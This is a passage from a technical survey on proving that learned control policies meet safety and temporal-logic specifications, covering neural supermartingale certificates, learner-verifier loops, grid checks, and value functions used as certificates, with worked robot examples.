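For continuous states, one can replace the network with a simpler function and treat the difference as a disturbance. Chatterjee and colleagues note that polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, which is true on any closed and bounded region. Suppose a network moves the vehicle by between 0.45 and 0.5 metres per step instead of exactly 0.5. The total disturbance w can then reach 0.35, so the condition becomes 0.35a ≤ 0.5a − 1, and C(x) = (20/3)x is a certificate. If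 the network sometimes moves the vehicle by only 0.3 metres, w can reach 0.5, and the condition 0.5a ≤ 0.5a − 1 has no solution. The limit on the difference must hold at every position, including untested ones, so proving it is a verification problem about the network.

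## Neural-network certificates for neural-network policies

One can keep the policy network, rather than approximate it by a simpler function, and make the certificate a neural network as well. A network can represent functions that no low-degree polynomial approximates well, and training it does not require polynomial dynamics. But training does not guarantee that the trained certificate meets the conditions of a proof rule, so a separate program has to check them.

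### The learner and the verifier

The search alternates between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner trains the certificate network on sampled states, using a loss that is positive wherever a sample violates a condition. The verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space. If it finds violations, the learner adds these counterexamples to its training data and retrains. The search ends when the verifier finds no violation, or when time runs out and the result is "unknown".

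The proof depends only on the verifier's final check, so bad training can waste time but cannot lead to a false proof. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, explains that the learner works from samples of the system's behaviour, while the verifier uses full knowledge of the model. A simulator is therefore enough for training but not for the proof.

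### From grid points to all states

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) gives such a check for noisy systems with continuous states. The next state is f(x, u, w), where x is the current state, u = π(x) is the policy's action and w is random noise. The certificate is a function V whose expected value falls by at least some ε > 0 in one step from every state outside a target region. This is the Streett supermartingale for recurrence, so the system almost surely visits the region infinitely often.

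Lechner and colleagues want to prove stability, which means that the system eventually enters the region and stays there. They assume that the system cannot leave the region once inside, so they only need to prove that it gets there. They also assume that the system never leaves a closed and bounded state space, which therefore serves as the invariant. V can be negative during training because a continuous function has a minimum on such a space, so adding a constant afterwards makes V non-negative.

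The verifier lays a grid over the state space, fine enough that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. The number τ is the mesh of the grid, and the distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their coordinates. At every grid point x, the verifier checks that

E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of V, f and π. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs.

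The margin τK makes the check at the grid points sufficient for all the states between them. Let y be a state within τ of the grid point x. The policy's actions in x and y differ by at most L_π τ, so for the same noise the next states differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The values of V at these next states differ by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V(x) and V(y) differ by at most L_V τ. These two bounds add up to τK, so V also falls in expectation from y. Because the grid has finitely many points, there is a smallest amount by which the expected fall at a grid point exceeds τK, and this amount can serve as ε.

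The expected value of a neural network usually has no formula, and an average over random samples would only estimate it, so the verifier computes an upper bound. It divides the possible noise into cells and finds an upper bound on V for each cell by passing the whole range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. It then averages these bounds, weighted by the probabilities of the cells.

Suppose that the vehicle moves 0.5 metres towards its dock at each step, and that the uneven floor also shifts it by a random amount, uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3 metres. Let V(x) = x be its distance from the dock. The policy always chooses the same action, so L_π = 0, and the other two constants are 1, which gives K = 2. If the verifier divides the noise into six cells of width 0.1, it overestimates the average shift by 0.05 and can prove an average fall in V of only 0.45 instead of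 0.5. This is enough if 2τ is less than 0.45. With τ = 0.22, five grid points cover all distances from 0.8 to 3 metres, so the verifier needs 30 bounds on V, six for each grid point, to prove that V falls on average from every state in that range.

The proof is valid but loose. It shows an average fall of only 0.45 − 0.44 = 0.01 per step, so from 3 metres it bounds the expected time to the dock by 3/0.01 = 300 steps. The true average fall would give a bound of 6 steps. A finer grid and smaller noise cells bring the two bounds closer together.

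### How the grid grows

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of dimensions. Suppose each coordinate ranges over an interval of length 1 and τ is 0.01. In d dimensions, the differences in the coordinates add up, so the cube around a grid point can extend only τ/d in each direction. The grid then has 50d points along each axis and (50d)ᵈ in total.

| Dimensions | Grid points | Time at a million points per second |
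|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 3.4 million | 3.4 seconds |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes |
| 5 | 980 billion | 11 days |
| 6 | 730 trillion | 23 years |

Halving τ multiplies these numbers by 2ᵈ, so small Lipschitz constants are valuable. With L_V = 5, L_f = 1 and L_π = 10, for example, K is 60, and V must fall by more than 0.6 at every grid point even with a mesh of 0.01. Lechner and colleagues therefore penalise large Lipschitz constants when they train the policy and the certificate. A policy that switches abruptly between a few fixed actions has no Lipschitz constant, so this method does not cover it.

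The experiments tested the method on two systems with two-dimensional states, a linear system with limited control forces and a pendulum that the policy has to balance upright. Random noise disturbed both. The policies had two hidden layers of 128 units and the certificates had one. The proof for the linear system took 559 seconds and four rounds of the loop, with a mesh of 0.002. The proof for the pendulum took 176 seconds and two rounds, with a mesh of 0.01.

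### Reaching a target and avoiding danger

A stability certificate proves that the system reaches the target region, but not that it avoids dangerous states on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extended the method to both requirements at once. They prove that with probability at least p, the system reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe one. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a non-negative function V such that:

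- V ≤ 1 in every initial state.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least some ε > 0 in expectation from every state outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − p).

V starts at 1 or less, so by the maximal inequality the probability that it reaches 1/(1 − p) before the system reaches the target is at most 1 − p. If V does not reach that level first, the system almost surely reaches the target safely, because V cannot keep falling by ε on average forever.

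This single function replaces both the safety supermartingale V₀ and the Streett supermartingale W, but it gives a slightly weaker bound. The robot on the ramp steps onto the stairs with probability 0.05 and otherwise into cell 3. If the dock is the target and ε = 0.01, V can be 0.015n in cell n and 1 on the ramp. For V to fall by at least 0.01 in expectation from the ramp, 0.95 · 0.045 + 0.05 · V(stairs) must be at most 0.99, so V(stairs) can be at most 18.9. This proves p = 0.947. Smaller values of ε bring the bound arbitrarily close to 0.95 but never to it, whereas V₀ and W gave exactly 0.95.

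The verifier uses the same grid check, with extra checks on the cells that overlap the initial and unsafe regions. Within a three-hour limit, Žikelić and colleagues proved a probability of 93.3% for a two-dimensional linear system, 92.1% for the pendulum and 90.4% for an agent steering around two obstacles. When they instead trained a stability certificate first and then derived a safety probability from it, they got 83.4% for the linear system and 47.9% for the pendulum, and the method failed on the obstacle task. Training for both requirements together worked better because a function that falls towards the target need not be large in the unsafe region.

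### What taking logarithms changes

A failure rate of almost 10% is too high for most safety-critical uses, but proving higher probabilities with the reach-avoid conditions takes more computation. V has to rise from at most 1 in the initial region to at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe one. That means a rise from 1 to 10 for p = 0.9, and from 1 to a million over the same distance for p = 0.999999. The Lipschitz constant grows accordingly, so the mesh has to be finer.

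Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent U = ln V instead. U is at most 0 in the initial region and at least ln(1/(1 − p)) in the unsafe one, which is only 13.8 for p = 0.999999. The condition on the expected value becomes

ln E[exp(U(x′))] ≤ U(x) − ε,

where x′ is the next state. If U satisfies these conditions, then exp(U) is a reach-avoid supermartingale, so the proof is the same as before.

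The gain comes from the grid check. If U changes by at most τK between a grid point and the states around it, then V changes by a factor of at most exp(τK), so the margin is a percentage of V instead of a fixed amount. Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference for p = 0.9999. Let K = 20 for U and τ = 0.001, and consider a state with U = 5, where V is about 148. Since V can be as large as 10,000, the ordinary check must allow for V changing up to 10,000 times as fast as U. Its margin is 0.001 · 20 · 10,000 = 200, and a non-negative function cannot fall by 200 from 148. The logarithmic check has a margin of 2%, or about 3. For the same margin, the ordinary check would need a mesh 68 times finer, or about 4,600 times as many grid points in two dimensions.

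Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants than the usual method, which multiplies the constants of the layers. For example, suppose a network has inputs x and y, hidden units h₁ = max(0, 4x − y) and h₂ = max(0, y − x), and output h₁ + 2h₂. Raising x by 1 can change the hidden units by up to 4 and 1, or 5 in total, and the output layer multiplies a change by at most 2, so the usual method gives 10. But the factor of 2 applies only to h₂, so weighting each hidden unit's change by its coefficient in the output gives 4 + 2 = 6. The two changes also have opposite signs. Their method partly accounts for this, which reduces the bound to 4. This is the exact value, because the output is 4x − y when only h₁ is active.

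The third improvement is to refine the grid only where necessary. If the check fails at a grid point only because the margin is too large, the verifier divides the cell around that point into smaller ones. If the point itself violates a condition, refinement cannot help, so the verifier returns the point to the learner.

The next table gives the highest probabilities that the full method proved in at least eight of ten runs, each limited to 30 minutes. The policy and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 units.

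| System | Dimensions | Probability | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Obstacles | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds |

Badings and colleagues reimplemented the older method for comparison. On the pendulum, it took 721 seconds to prove 80% and failed at 90%. Most of the improvement came from the logarithms. With them alone, the method reached 99.9999% in 218 seconds, while with the better Lipschitz constants alone it reached only 90%. On the planar robot, neither improvement worked alone.

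The logarithms solve the problem of high probabilities but not that of dimension. In a preliminary test with a four-dimensional system, the method proved a probability of 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. A policy that acts on camera images has thousands of inputs, far too many for any grid.

### Which policy the proof is about

In most of these experiments, the learner trained the policy as well as the certificate. When the verifier found a counterexample, the learner could change the certificate, the policy or both. The proof applies to the final policy, which may differ from the one that reinforcement learning produced.

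Žikelić and colleagues measured how much this freedom matters by training three policies for only 20 rounds instead of the usual 100, then running the loop with the policies held fixed. The loop found no certificate for any of them. When the learner could also adjust the policy, the loop proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still failed on the pendulum. The failures with fixed policies do not prove that those policies were unsafe, because a policy with a large Lipschitz constant can behave well and still be too difficult for the grid check.

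Badings and colleagues frame their problem as verifying a given policy, but their learner also updates the policy. They started from policies that four standard reinforcement learning algorithms had trained without a penalty on Lipschitz constants. The loop reached 99.9999% for most of these policies, but proofs tended to take longer when the initial policy had been trained for longer. On the task with obstacles, under one of two settings of the learner, the loop succeeded with policies that two of the algorithms had trained for 100,000 steps but failed with policies that the same algorithms had trained for a million.

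Like the joint search with templates, the adjustment doesn't use the training reward, so the operator has to measure the policy's performance again. Lechner and colleagues kept the policy fixed, but they had trained it with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, so their results don't show that the method works for policies trained without regard to verification.

### Temporal logic for hardware

For systems without randomness, neural certificates already cover much more of temporal logic. Giacobbe and colleagues, whose dual rule ranks violations of a specification, train a small network for each state of the automaton that recognises violations. Their systems are digital circuits whose inputs can take any value at each step.

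One of their examples is a buffer that fills from 0 to 7 packets and empties again, forever. The specification is that the buffer is full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. The automaton for violations waits and at some point guesses that the buffer will never again be full, or never again be empty. If it guesses that the buffer will never again be full, the certificate from then on is 1 plus the number of steps until the buffer is next full. This number falls at every step, and when it reaches 1 the buffer is full, so the guess was wrong. While the automaton is waiting, the certificate is 14, the largest value it can have after a guess.

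Giacobbe and colleagues verify the certificate without a grid. They round the trained network's weights so that it uses only integer arithmetic, and an SMT solver then searches for a circuit step that violates the ranking conditions. If the solver proves that no such step exists, the rounded network is a valid certificate for every state. The rounding cannot invalidate the proof because the solver checks the rounded network itself.

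The method solved 180 of 194 tasks from ten circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The better of two commercial tools solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. The networks had only two hidden layers, of 8 and 5 units, and in all but four tasks the learner needed no counterexamples from the solver. Checking took longer than training in 97% of the tasks. The method failed on all ten tasks for one design, a video controller, because training got stuck before it satisfied the conditions on the samples.

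The method cannot prove a specification such as G not-stairs because it uses no invariant. Once the robot is on the stairs, the automaton stays in an accepting state, and the ranking function would have to decrease forever. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues) extends neural model checking because ranking functions by themselves prove only that good events keep happening.

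### Building a long task from short proofs

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) goes beyond a single reach-avoid requirement under random noise by splitting a task into steps and proving each step separately. Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel, deliver it and drive to its dock, avoiding the stairs throughout. Each step is a reach-avoid requirement with its own certificate. The certificate for the delivery has to cover every state in which the robot may have collected the parcel, and the certificate for the drive to the dock has to cover every state in which it may have delivered the parcel. If each step then succeeds with probability at least 0.99, whatever happened before, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.99³, or about 0.97.

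The steps can have separate policies or share one, as long as the robot tracks which step it is on. Each step's proof involves a simpler function than a proof of the whole task would, but each step needs a higher probability of success than the whole task does. This makes logarithmic certificates particularly useful. The product of the steps' probabilities can also underestimate the probability for the whole task, because each step's probability is calculated for its worst possible starting state.

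This method works for tasks that end. If the robot must repeat the round forever, the bound after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which tends to zero even if the robot succeeds with probability one. Reach-avoid certificates cannot give a bound of exactly 1 when there is an unsafe region, because 1/(1 − p) is undefined at p = 1.

Some specifications do not break down into steps. For example, "if jobs arrive infinitely often, the robot completes jobs infinitely often" contains no target that the robot must reach by itself, because jobs might stop arriving.

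### The missing method for general specifications

Chaining, stability and reach-avoid proofs thus cover only some omega-regular properties. In May 2026, Abate and colleagues wrote that no data-driven method yet existed for computing supermartingale certificates for omega-regular properties in general, and no later work appears to have closed this gap. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (October 2026) deals with monitoring certificates rather than finding them.

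A solution could adapt existing methods. The learner could train one network per automaton state, as for hardware, and one certificate per Streett pair. The verifier could use the grid check, but in any cell that crosses a boundary between labels, it would have to check the conditions for both of the automaton's possible moves. For example, in the noisy linear system that has to settle between −1 and 1, the automaton moves to q1 when it reads 0.99 and to q0 when it reads 1.01. W may have very different values after these two moves, so a Lipschitz constant cannot bound the change in W across the boundary.

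The invariant is harder to obtain. The certificate for that system is valid only because the invariant keeps x at or below 0.9 in q1, a limit that is not in the specification. A learner would have to discover such limits itself, and the verifier would have to prove that no noise can push the system past them. Abate and colleagues propose deriving the Streett supermartingales from value functions, which many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate.

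## Value functions as certificates

A policy's value function V gives the total discounted reward that the policy collects on average from each state onward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in three steps counts as 0.9³ = 0.729. If the robot receives its reward at the dock, V is larger where the dock is closer. A constant minus V therefore falls as the robot approaches the dock, as a certificate for GF dock must.

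### Rewards from an automaton

The usual way to train a policy on an LTL specification is to run an automaton for the specification alongside the environment and give a reward whenever the automaton visits an accepting state. The learner does not have to construct the product of the automaton and the environment, because it can update the automaton's state from the labels observed at each step (*One Subgoal at a Time*, 2025). The policy receives the automaton's state as an extra input, which gives it the memory it needs for tasks such as visiting two offices in turn.

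Most methods use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and let the agent choose its guessed jumps as extra actions. An agent that jumps too early receives no reward for the rest of the episode, but it can guess differently in the next one. In their 2019 paper on automata for MDPs, Hahn and colleagues explain that finding the right jump is harder for a learner, which has to try the jumps out, than for a model checker, which works backwards from the accepting states. Their experiments suggest that learning improves when the automaton allows fewer wrong guesses and lets the agent correct them.

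Some automata have several accepting sets, and an accepting run must visit each of them infinitely often. For such automata, *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) rewards the agent only for reaching a set it has not yet visited in the current round. A robot that must keep visiting two offices, for example, gets no further reward for waiting in one of them.

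### Frequent rewards and certain rewards

Giving the same reward for every accepting visit can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a robot can take a safe route that brings it to its dock every tenth step, or a shortcut that leads down the stairs with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a dock where it can stay for good. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step at a dock, the safe route has a value of about 10 and the shortcut about 50. A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help, because both values grow in about the same proportion. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison and gives a four-cell example in which an earlier reward scheme fails for the same reason.

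Their remedy is to end the run with probability 1 − ζ after each visit to an accepting state, by moving it to a special goal state. The agent maximises its probability of reaching that goal state. A run with k accepting visits reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however rare the visits are. Giving a reward of 1 − ζ at each accepting visit and discounting by ζ only at those visits yields the same values. When ζ is close to 1, a run that eventually stops visiting accepting states has a value close to 0.

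Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has a threshold below 1 such that, for any ζ above it, a policy that is optimal for this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. Let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best, which is positive because only finitely many policies need to be considered. Let f be the largest expected number of accepting visits before a run settles in a bottom component. The reward overstates a policy's satisfaction probability by at most (1 − ζ)f, so only the best policies can maximise the reward once (1 − ζ)f is less than δ.

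Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that discounting only at accepting states can leave Q-learning with wrong estimates. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates each action's value and corrects the estimate after every step. If all the estimates start at 1, the corrections never lower them. They therefore add a much weaker discount at non-accepting states, and prove that V tends to the probability of satisfaction as both discount factors approach 1 at suitable rates. Their experiments used factors of 0.99 at accepting states and 0.99999 elsewhere. For the robot on the ramp, these factors give a value of 0.946, close to the true probability of 0.95. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) relies on the same theorem.

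### An optimal policy and a trained one

These theorems are about optimal policies, which training may not produce. The threshold for ζ depends on δ and f, which depend on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, writes that it is unclear in practice how to choose the settings that ensure optimality. Q-learning also converges only in the limit, and only if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance, except for formulas that can be decided within a bounded number of steps.

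An experiment by Hahn and colleagues shows how this can go wrong even on a small model. The agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting visits along the way but none at its end, so it violates the specification. The second has them only at its end and satisfies the specification with probability 1. In theory the second chain is better for every ζ, but when ζ = 0.5, twenty accepting visits followed by none have a value of 0.999999, which sampling can hardly distinguish from 1. After 20,000 episodes with a low ζ, Q-learning gave the two chains equal values, and its policy satisfied the specification with probability 0.5. It learned to choose the second chain only when ζ was close enough to 1.

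For continuous states, Hasanbeig and colleagues use neural networks and support their method with experiments rather than a theorem. Even an optimal policy may satisfy the specification with a probability of only 0.6, if no policy does better. If the model is finite and known, a model checker can determine whether the trained policy meets the specification, but otherwise the policy needs a separate proof.

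### The robot's value function

In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues start from a fixed policy, which need not be optimal for anything. They prove that if it satisfies the specification with probability one, and some additional bounds hold, then

W = C − V

is a Streett supermartingale. Here V is the policy's value function for a suitable reward, and C is a constant that V never exceeds.

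For GF dock, the reward is 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, no state can be worth more than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so C = 10 is enough. The robot's values satisfy

V(0) = 1 + 0.9 · V(3) and V(n) = 0.9 · (2/3 · V(n − 1) + 1/3 · V(n)) for n = 1, 2, 3.

The second equation simplifies to V(n) = (6/7) · V(n − 1), and solving for V(0) gives the following values:

| Cell | V | W = 10 − V | Expected change in W |
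|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (dock) | 2.308 | 7.692 | +0.855 |
| 1 | 1.978 | 8.022 | −0.220 |
| 2 | 1.696 | 8.304 | −0.188 |
| 3 | 1.454 | 8.546 | −0.162 |

W is a valid certificate because it falls by at least 0.16 on average at each step outside the dock and rises only at the dock. The fall comes from the discount. Outside the dock the robot receives no immediate reward, so V(s) is 0.9 times the expected value at the next state. That expected value is therefore V(s)/0.9, which exceeds V(s) by V(s)/9.

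The soundness proof for Streett supermartingales gives an upper bound of 8.546/0.162, or about 53, on the expected number of steps from cell 3 to the dock. The true value is 4.5. Most of the excess comes from C, which is larger than necessary. With C = V(0), the function is 0 at the dock and 0.855 in cell 3, and the bound drops to 5.3.

### The bound on the waiting time

The same argument works for any set T that the policy must visit infinitely often. With a reward of 1 in T, V rises in expectation by (1/γ − 1) · V(s) from every state s outside T. For a certificate, this rise must be at least some fixed ε > 0, so V needs a positive lower bound.

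Abate and colleagues obtain a lower bound on the rise by assuming that the expected time to reach T is at most some number H from every state in the invariant. If τ is the time to reach T, then V(s) is at least the average of γ^τ, because the first visit alone earns a reward of 1. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at least γ to the power of the average τ, which is at least γᴴ. The rise is therefore at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹. For the robot, H = 4.5 gives 0.069. The actual minimum is 0.162, mainly because the robot earns further rewards after its first visit.

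The assumption is essential. In the endless corridor where the robot moves towards the dock with probability 0.4, V is positive in every cell, so C − V decreases in expectation everywhere outside the dock. Yet the robot almost surely stops returning to the dock eventually. The expected decrease shrinks towards zero as the robot gets farther from the dock, so no single ε > 0 bounds it from below in every cell.

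When the robot moves towards the dock with probability 0.6, it returns infinitely often, and W(n) = n is a certificate. But C − V still fails, for the same reason. No other reward with a bounded value function would work either, because W would then never exceed some constant K, and the expected time to reach the dock would be at most K/ε from every cell, however distant. Value functions can therefore serve as certificates only when a single bound on the expected waiting time holds across the whole invariant. This is a mild restriction for a robot in a warehouse, but it excludes many systems with unbounded counters.

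### Rewards for other Streett pairs

A policy trained with a limit-deterministic automaton also chooses the automaton's jumps, so its specification reduces to visiting one set of accepting states infinitely often. The reward above is sufficient for this case. For a general Streett pair (A, B), the reward must also account for runs that satisfy the pair by visiting A only finitely often. Abate and colleagues give two rewards that do this.

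The goal reward is 1 in B and in every settled state, one from which the run almost surely never visits A or B again. Using this reward requires that the system almost surely reach B or a settled state from every state in the invariant, and that the expected time to do so be at most H from every state of A outside B. Before the reward begins, W falls as it did for the robot. In a settled state the reward continues forever, so V equals C and W stays at 0.

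In the noisy linear system x′ = 0.5x + w, the settled states are those where the automaton is in q1 and x is between −1 and 1. From x = 100, the system takes 8 steps to reach them. With γ = 0.9, W starts at 10 · (1 − 0.9⁸) ≈ 5.7. It falls by 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 at the first step and by more at each later one until it reaches 0 at step 8, where it stays. The certificate x + 1, found by hand in the 2024 paper, started at 101.

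Assigning this reward requires knowing the settled states, which depend on the policy. Finding them means solving part of the verification problem in advance, and Abate and colleagues call this generally unrealistic.

The penalty reward avoids this. It is r > 0 in B, −1 in A outside B, and 0 elsewhere. The discount γ applies only in states of A or B, so a step outside both sets leaves V unchanged on average, as the Streett rule permits. The assumption is that, from every state in the invariant, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is at most H. Kura and Unno's criterion for a Streett supermartingale requires this number to be finite from each state but does not require a common bound across states.

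In a state of A outside B, V is −1 plus γ times the expected next value, so the expected rise is 1 + (1 − γ) · E[V(s′)]. The discounted penalties before the next visit to B total at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) on average, again by Jensen's inequality. If r is large enough, V is non-negative in B, so E[V(s′)] is at least −(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) and the expected rise is at least γᴴ.

Abate and colleagues require r to be at least (γ^−(H+1) − 1)/(1 − γ), which grows exponentially with H. With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, r would have to exceed two million. The simpler condition r ≥ γ/(1 − γ) is enough to make V non-negative in B, because the discounted future penalties never total more than 1/(1 − γ). This threshold doesn't depend on H and is 99 for γ = 0.99, so one can set the reward without knowing anything about the policy.

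For GF dock, the two rewards give the same certificate up to scale. With γ = 0.9 and r = 9, the penalty reward in every cell is 10 times the goal reward, minus 1, so W is 10 times as large under the penalty reward.

The penalty and goal rewards differ in a version of the lending casino that caps each gambler's wealth at 10 dollars. Every gambler still ends up in debt forever, after at most 176 solvent rounds on average, so the penalty reward yields a certificate. The goal reward yields none, because B is empty and any debtor might become solvent again, so there are no settled states and the reward never arrives. Abate and colleagues describe reaching B or a settled state as equivalent to satisfying the pair. This holds on finite chains, but the example shows that it can fail on infinite ones.

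A practical drawback of the penalty reward is that it leaves some steps undiscounted. Standard methods for estimating V converge because each update shrinks the error by the factor γ. Without a discount on some steps, the error is only guaranteed to shrink over several updates. How this affects learning is an open question.

### The maze experiment

Abate and colleagues tested both rewards on a maze of 20 by 20 cells with walls and holes. A robot that tries to move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to either side with probability 1/6 each. It can also choose to stay where it is. Letters mark the zones that the specifications mention. For each of eight specifications, they compared a policy that satisfies it with probability one and a policy that does not:

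| Specification | Automaton states | Probability under the violating policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reach b | 2 | 0.176 |
| Reach b and avoid holes | 3 | 0.453 |
| Eventually stay in e and avoid holes | 3 | 0.105 |
| Visit b infinitely often | 2 | 0.217 |
| Visit a and b infinitely often and avoid holes | 6 | 0.833 |
| If a or b recurs forever, eventually leave e for good | 7 | 0.021 |
| Visit c, then d, then a and b infinitely often, and avoid holes | 6 | 0.077 |
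| If a recurs forever, so does b or c | 3 | 0.074 |

The invariant was the set of reachable product states. Solving one linear equation per state gave the exact V, and the Streett conditions were then checked in every state of the invariant. The certificates were valid for all eight policies that satisfied the specification and invalid for all eight that violated it. The model checker PRISM confirmed each verdict.

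The theory predicts this outcome, because the Streett rule is sound and, on a finite model, the waiting times of a satisfying policy always have a common bound. The experiment confirms that the theorems and the code are correct, but it doesn't prove anything that PRISM could not prove. The certificate for the policy that succeeds with probability 0.83 fails without indicating how close the policy comes to satisfying the specification. A quantitative proof would also need a safety supermartingale, which the two rewards do not provide.

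### Estimated values

The method would be most useful where a learning algorithm has to estimate V because nobody can compute it exactly. As with neural certificates, the proof depends only on the final check, so any function W that passes is a valid certificate, even if it estimates C − V poorly and nobody has verified the theorems' assumptions. The theorems only explain why a value function is a good candidate.

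In the corridor, any estimate passes the check if it decreases with distance from the dock. For example, with estimates of 2.5, 2.0, 1.7 and 1.4 for cells 0 to 3, W falls by an expected 0.33, 0.2 and 0.2 in cells 1 to 3. Estimates of 2.5, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.5 fail in cell 3, where W rises by an expected 0.07. The policy is the same in both cases, so a failed check may come from an error in the estimate rather than in the policy.

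The tolerable error depends on the discount factor γ. If every estimate is within e of the true value, the estimated expected fall is at most 2e smaller than the true one, so the check passes as long as e is less than half the smallest true fall. For the robot, that limit is about 0.08. If each job instead starts 100 cells from the dock and every move succeeds, the fall at the far end is only 3 millionths with γ = 0.9, because a reward 100 steps away is discounted to almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, the fall is 0.0058.

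A discount factor too close to 1 also causes trouble. With the factor of 0.99999 that Bozkurt and colleagues use between accepting visits, the robot's V is about 0.996 in every cell and W falls by only 0.00001 per step. With no discount between accepting visits, as in the scheme of Hahn and colleagues, V is 1 in every cell and W doesn't fall at all. So the value function from training may be unsuitable as a certificate even if training went perfectly. One can keep the policy and estimate a new value function for it with a discount suited to the length of its trips. This is easier than training because the policy no longer changes.

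Abate and colleagues have not yet tried the method with learned values or continuous states. A neural network would then have to represent V, and its errors would add to those from limited data. The check would also have to cover infinitely many states, using neural-certificate methods and a known model of the system. If the check failed, the cause could be the network, the data, the discount or the policy, and Abate and colleagues leave open how to tell which.

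The invariant is a separate problem, left to other methods. It again has to exclude the stairs, where V is 0 and W does not fall. For the corridor robot, the condition V ≥ 1.4 happens to describe the right set, cells 0 to 3. But a high value does not imply that the robot will stay in such a set. With γ = 0.9, the ramp has a value of 0.9 · 0.95 · 1.454, or about 1.24, although one step in twenty from there ends on the stairs.

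## What a proved policy guarantees in use

A valid certificate proves that the robot satisfies the formula with the stated probability, provided that it runs exactly this policy, its surroundings behave as the model describes, it starts in a covered state and the labels are correct. The corridor certificate, for example, covers every start in cells 0 to 3 but not a start at the stairs. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the dock sensor responds in cell 1 as well as at the dock. The robot would then turn round one cell early, and the recorded labels would satisfy GF dock while the battery ran flat.

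### Small errors in the model

In the model, no step from cells 0 to 3 leads to the stairs. If the robot has the one-in-a-million chance of slipping from cell 3 on the real floor, the model is wrong by only a millionth, but the true probability of satisfying the specification is 0 instead of 1. At one step every ten seconds, a robot falls after about 14 months on average, and the first fall in a warehouse with 100 robots comes after about four days.

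Over an eight-hour shift of 2,880 steps, by contrast, the slip lowers the probability of staying off the stairs by less than 0.1%. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) points out that discounted rewards are similarly stable, whereas LTL properties over infinite runs are not. With a discount factor of 0.99, the slip changes the value of the robot's policy by about 0.003%, so the training reward would not reveal it.

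An error in the model can also make the wrong policy look best. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, however small the error, a policy that is optimal in the model can satisfy a safety formula with probability 0 in reality, even when another policy satisfies it with probability 1. For example, suppose a robot on a ledge can wait or jump. In reality, waiting is always safe and jumping is always fatal. In the model, waiting has a probability δ of a fatal fall at each step, and jumping has a probability δ of reaching permanent safety. A robot that keeps waiting in the model eventually falls with probability 1, so jumping is the better choice there for every δ > 0.

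### Proofs for a set of models

One remedy is to prove the certificate's conditions for every model in a set that should contain the real system. In an interval MDP, each transition probability can lie anywhere in a given range. The distance W(n) = n remains a certificate for any range of grip probabilities above zero, but the probability of slipping onto the stairs must be exactly zero. Observation cannot establish that this probability is zero, though a rail in front of the stairs might ensure that it is.

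*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) calculates how accurate an estimated model must be to ensure that a ranking certificate computed from it is valid for the real system. The certificate V(s) is the expected number of steps from s to the target in the estimated model, so in that model V falls by exactly 1 per step on average. Let B be the largest value of V, and let η be the sum of the errors in all the transition probabilities. In the real system, V falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average, so it is still a certificate if η < 1/B.

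For the corridor without its stairs, B is 4.5, so V remains valid under any total error below 0.22. With the stairs, no such V exists, because this version of the rule requires progress from every state and a robot on the stairs makes none.

Akshay and colleagues tried the formula on seven small models, including these four:

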